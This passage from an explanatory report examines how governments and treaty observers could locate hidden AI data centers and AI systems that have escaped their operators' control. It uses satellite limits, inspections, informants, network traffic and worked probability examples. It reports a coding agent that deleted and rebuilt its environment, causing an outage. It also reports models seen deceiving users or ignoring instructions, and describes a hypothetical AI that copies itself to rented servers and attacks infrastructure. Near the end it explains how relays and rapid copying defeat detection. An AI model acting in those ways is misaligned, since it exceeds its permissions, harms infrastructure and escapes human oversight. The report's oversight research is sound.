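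Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how well observers can carry out the first two steps for facilities of different sizes. The power figures in the table use their rule of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but observers can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Observers can't rule it out |
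| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect, resembles a hospital or hotel | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study, Clymer's test of an image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. The first claim is a little overstated, because recognising a data center in a test image is easier than finding one in a whole country, where false alarms would far outnumber real sites. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones, though.

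Smaller facilities are also harder to find because there are more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts worldwide, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Those figures include only buildings already listed as data centers.

Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the detection limit is a level of power, and the number of chips that corresponds to it varies. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. That is 50% more than the rule used for the table gives.

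Dividing hardware among several buyers also makes it harder to find. If the importers sold equal shares of the 1,111 servers from India to eight customers, each would need about 1.4 megawatts, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

Other sensors could help with small sites, but mostly at close range. Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can reveal working machinery, even underground, but someone has to place the sensors near a building already under suspicion. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace.

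Some proposed treaties would require observers to find much smaller facilities than these methods can. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Another would prohibit computing facilities above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 H100s, depending on the number format. Open-source methods might help enforce the second rule but are almost useless for the first.

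### Why treaty researchers add inspections and informants

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites would find a data center if a state spread its chips over many buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they judge that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, provided it had the chips. With H100s, such a cluster would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 H100s. Google has already trained models across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve. A state could afford to split a training run this way even if doing so made it 30 percent more expensive.

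However, twenty sites also give observers twenty chances. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding each one, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

The true figure would probably be lower, because a disguise that works at one site is likely to work at the others. Still, finding one site could lead to others, much as Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi from a site it already knew in Indiana. Splitting a training run also sends some traffic over long-distance links, where an intelligence agency might detect it, though public routing data wouldn't show it.

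The power needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, better algorithms cut the required computing about threefold and chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A training run that needed 100 megawatts would need about 21 megawatts a year later and about 4 megawatts after two years, which is below the satellite limit. These estimates are a few years old, and a country that can't buy new chips would miss part of the gain. The trends matter less to a government worried only about the most capable systems of the day, because whoever has the most computing power will probably still have the most capable systems.

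Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about remote sensing. They expect it to reveal large AI facilities and consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed ones, because the chips' heat is hard to mask. The published evidence for this is weak. Thermal images have shown that parts of known sites were running, but nobody has demonstrated using them to search for hidden data centers.

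Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a data center could avoid infrared detection by releasing its heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues studied this for a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed and found that satellites would probably not detect the warmer water in most open coastal areas. Observers would have a better chance of finding the cluster during construction, which requires specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels that satellites can follow.

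Underwater clusters would also be hard to keep running. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a disguised industrial building on land a much easier way to hide a data center. Equipment could arrive in ordinary deliveries, and staff could come and go without seeming out of place.

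Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods in a "Swiss cheese" model, so that one method catches what another misses. For example, customs data might reveal chips in a building that looks ordinary from above. But almost every method is weaker against small clusters. A cluster of 100 chips has inconspicuous cooling, a modest electricity bill and a small import record, so every method could miss it.

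They add inspections because satellites and customs records can't show what software a data center is running. Inspectors could compare the chips with a declared inventory and examine activity logs if the chips keep them. They also suggest challenge inspections, which a member country can request at short notice when it suspects another of a violation, as under the ban on chemical weapons. All these inspections require the consent of the state being inspected, so they would be of little use against a government that refuses them.

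Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements, because a state could get around them even if observers used them well. Their main methods are security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and information from people. Satellites still help indirectly, because a state that has to hide a data center from them needs more contractors and staff, any of whom might talk. Suppliers are another source of information, since a data center needs many specialised components besides chips, and the companies that deliver them keep records.

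Developing a large AI model involves many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting everyone who built and maintained the data centers. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers shared 83 million dollars for reporting the American investment bank Merrill Lynch. But those whistleblowers had legal protection under American law, which a North Korean engineer does not have. A state could also limit the project to a few people it watches closely. Of the methods based on people, Baker and colleagues think espionage is the most likely to work without the suspected state's cooperation.

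### Training a model and running one

These proposals are mainly designed to catch large training runs. Baker and colleagues cover both training and widespread use, but only at a scale of thousands of chips over several months. Wasil and colleagues leave unauthorised use of a finished model to future research.

A trained model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. *Signals in the Noise* cites a minimum of eight to sixteen chips for a frontier-capable system, so one or two H100 servers would be enough. Designs that need at least 72 chips would draw roughly 100 kilowatts if they used H100s. The minimum for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, depends on its size and how much the operator compresses it.

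Teague and colleagues' training cluster would draw as much power as nearly 15,000 of these eight-chip servers. A single server would hardly be noticeable in a commercial data center, let alone from space, and it could sit in a university's server room or a company's basement. Each of the 1,111 servers that went from India to Russia could in principle run a copy of a model that needs eight chips. Finding Russia's largest AI data centers therefore wouldn't rule out that a particular model was running somewhere else.

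But a thousand copies on separate eight-chip servers would need about 10 megawatts, enough to reach the satellite limit if all the servers were in one place. Detection is most realistic when the danger comes from training a new frontier model or running an existing one on a very large scale. If a few copies are enough to do serious harm, these methods are unlikely to find the hardware.

Some AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, need no AI chips of their own. *Signals in the Noise* explains that an agent can run on an ordinary laptop and send its requests to a model at a cloud company. It estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (pieces of text) a day, costing about $75. That is about $2,250 a month, which would not stand out among a small software company's bills.

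A dangerous system may also be running in a well-known data center with its operator's permission. *Signals in the Noise* describes an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody had to locate the data center in that case. When an organisation loses control of an AI system it has deployed itself, the difficulty is noticing what the system is doing and knowing whom to call.

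### What a tip or the system's own traffic would add

An employee who knows the site could provide the address, the type of chips and the name of the model, which would cover the first three steps at once. Contractors and neighbours usually know less. An electrician might report that a warehouse owner has ordered far more cooling than a warehouse needs, which suggests a data center but not what it runs. Such a tip still helps because analysts can check one address instead of searching a whole country.

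Tips can also be mistaken or invented. An employee may mistake ordinary servers for AI servers, and a rival company or a hostile government may invent a report to cast suspicion on a building. Analysts should therefore look for details they can check but an outsider could not easily know, such as the date a transformer arrived.

The system's behavior could also provide leads. *Signals in the Noise* recommends collecting conversations that users publish, because they sometimes show a model deceiving people or ignoring instructions. One project has documented hundreds of such incidents. These records may identify the model, but not the building it runs in. Satellite images can show the building but not which model runs there, so the two sources would complement each other if something connected them, such as an internet address.

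How much the network traffic reveals depends on where the model runs. If the agent runs on a local computer but uses a model hosted by a large AI company, each step of its reasoning sends a request to that company. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* considered monitoring this traffic the most reliable current method. However, many legitimate programs send similar requests, so only an unusual volume or pattern would stand out. An outside observer also needs access to network records, which are hard to get from Russia or Iran.

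The AI company has much better information because it can see which account sends the requests and from which address. It can also close the account, so the quickest response might be to contact the company without finding the agent's computer. During Iran's shutdowns, an agent there that relied on a foreign model would have lost its connection unless its operator had special access or a satellite link.

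If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, there are no such requests. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that the system would leave almost no traces visible from outside, apart from whatever it does on the internet, such as publishing code. The June 2026 study concludes that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It calls its methods exploratory because its authors knew of no confirmed case on which to test them.

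An address can also be misleading when the system does contact other machines. The operator may send the traffic through a relay, such as a VPN server, so that the recipient sees only the relay's address. As IPinfo's tests showed, the relay may not even be in the country that the VPN service advertises. An attack that appears to come from Moscow could therefore come from a system in another country, perhaps run by someone who wants Russia to be blamed.

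Delay measurements won't locate an AI system behind a relay, because a ping to the relay measures only the distance to the relay. Observers could instead time how long the system takes to answer a question, but a language model often needs more than 200 milliseconds to write an answer. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the machine could be up to 20,000 kilometers away, about half the circumference of the Earth, so it could be anywhere in the world.

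If the system runs on a rented machine, the address may correctly identify the data center, but the customer may be in another country and the owner of the building may know nothing about the system. The hosting company could still switch off the machine and provide payment and login records. But the operator may have copies elsewhere or move the system to another hosting company, as bot operators did after the strikes on Yandex.

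### Combining weak evidence

Analysts will rarely have one piece of evidence that settles whether a building is the right one, so they have to combine several weaker pieces. A common method starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the building is the right one before the new evidence is considered. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the building is the right one divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. If the pieces are independent, analysts can multiply the prior odds by all the ratios to get the updated odds.

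The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a reliable tip places one AI data center in an industrial district with 201 large buildings. The prior odds for any one building are 1:200. Analysts then collect three pieces of evidence about one of them:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A satellite image shows large cooling units | 10 |
| A local news article mentions very high power use | 3 |
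| A business directory lists an AI company as the tenant | 5 |

Posterior odds = 1/200 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 150/200 = 0.75

Probability = 0.75 ÷ (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43 percent

The evidence has raised the probability from 0.5 percent to 43 percent, but the building is still more likely to be something else. The probability would be lower if the article and the directory entry both came from the same anonymous post. Counting that post once, with the higher ratio of 5, gives odds of 50/200, or a probability of 20 percent. If the analyst also read the blurry shapes on the roof as cooling units because of the post, the image adds little independent evidence. Even a ratio of 10 for all the evidence together would then give a probability of only about 5 percent.

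Evidence can be related even when it comes from separate sources. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, which is true in the sense that hiding a site from one doesn't hide it from the other. But a cryptocurrency mine or a large cold store would have both visible cooling units and a steady electricity load. Once analysts have seen the cooling units, the steady load adds less than its likelihood ratio suggests, because many of the harmless buildings still under consideration would have one too. Evidence about the chips or the tenant is more likely to rule out those buildings.

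The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. In the earlier example of a country with 2 million buildings and five large AI data centers, a classifier with one false alarm per thousand buildings had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but a flagged building had only a 0.25 percent chance of being a data center. The tip in the illustration reduces the candidates to 201 buildings, which is why much weaker evidence leads to a much higher probability there.

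The 43 percent is also only the probability that the building is an AI data center. If the country had five similar sites and the analysts had no reason to prefer one of them, the chance that this building ran the dangerous system would be about 9 percent. If an independent witness who had worked there described what the building contains, and that account had a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability that it is an AI data center would rise from 43 to 94 percent. The witness might also know which model runs there.

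In a real case, nobody would know these ratios precisely. Researchers could estimate some of them by measuring how often cooling units or steady loads occur at ordinary buildings in Russia or Iran. Until they do, a calculation like this mainly helps analysts see which assumptions the conclusion depends on and avoid counting the same lead twice.

### How quickly the evidence arrives

The fastest sources provide the least information about buildings. The table combines the delays reported in earlier sections with a rough estimate for new satellite images.

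| Source | Delay | Main use in a search |
|---|---|---|
| Routing data | Minutes | Finding the operator that announces an address |
| Outage monitors | About 5 to 10 minutes | Seeing which networks have failed |
| Internet-wide scans | About 12 hours for a typical new server, months for all ports | Finding public services |
| New satellite image | Probably days, longer with clouds or wartime restrictions | Checking a known site |
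| Existing high-resolution image | Can be several months old | Following construction |
| Records of individual shipments | About two months after the last shipment in the Indian case | Identifying chips and importers |
| National trade statistics | Months to more than two years | Estimating total imports |
| Tip from an insider | Minutes to never | Linking a building to a system |

These delays are short enough for analysts to follow the construction of a very large training site, which takes many months. Training can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI notes that the same data centers may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, so analysts who had watched the construction would still have to find out what the site was for. They would at least have time to look for tenants, suppliers and power connections.

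Trade records may come too late to identify even a large cluster before it starts running. If a Russian buyer took three months to put the first servers from India into operation, those servers could have been running since the summer of 2024, well before Bloomberg reported on them.

A finished model can move much faster than a building. Suppose its files take up one terabyte and the operator has a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

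8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

Copying the system would take about 13 minutes, so it could be running in another country before analysts had ordered a satellite image. Even hardware can move within weeks, as Yandex's supercomputers apparently did in October 2026, so the computers may no longer be at an address that was correct a month earlier.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system escapes its developers' control, copies itself to many rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure. Governments shut down and delete every copy. The scenario leaves out how the governments find the servers, which would probably be the hardest part for an outside observer.

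Analysts could save some of this time by compiling a list of large data centers in advance, with their operators, addresses and emergency contacts. They could also rent servers beforehand to match a cloud company's IP addresses to its sites, which would have worked for Yandex. The list would let a government start with a few dozen known sites instead of 2 million buildings. But if the system is running on one rented server, the government would have to ask the hosting company to find it, and in Russia, Iran or North Korea that company may not answer.
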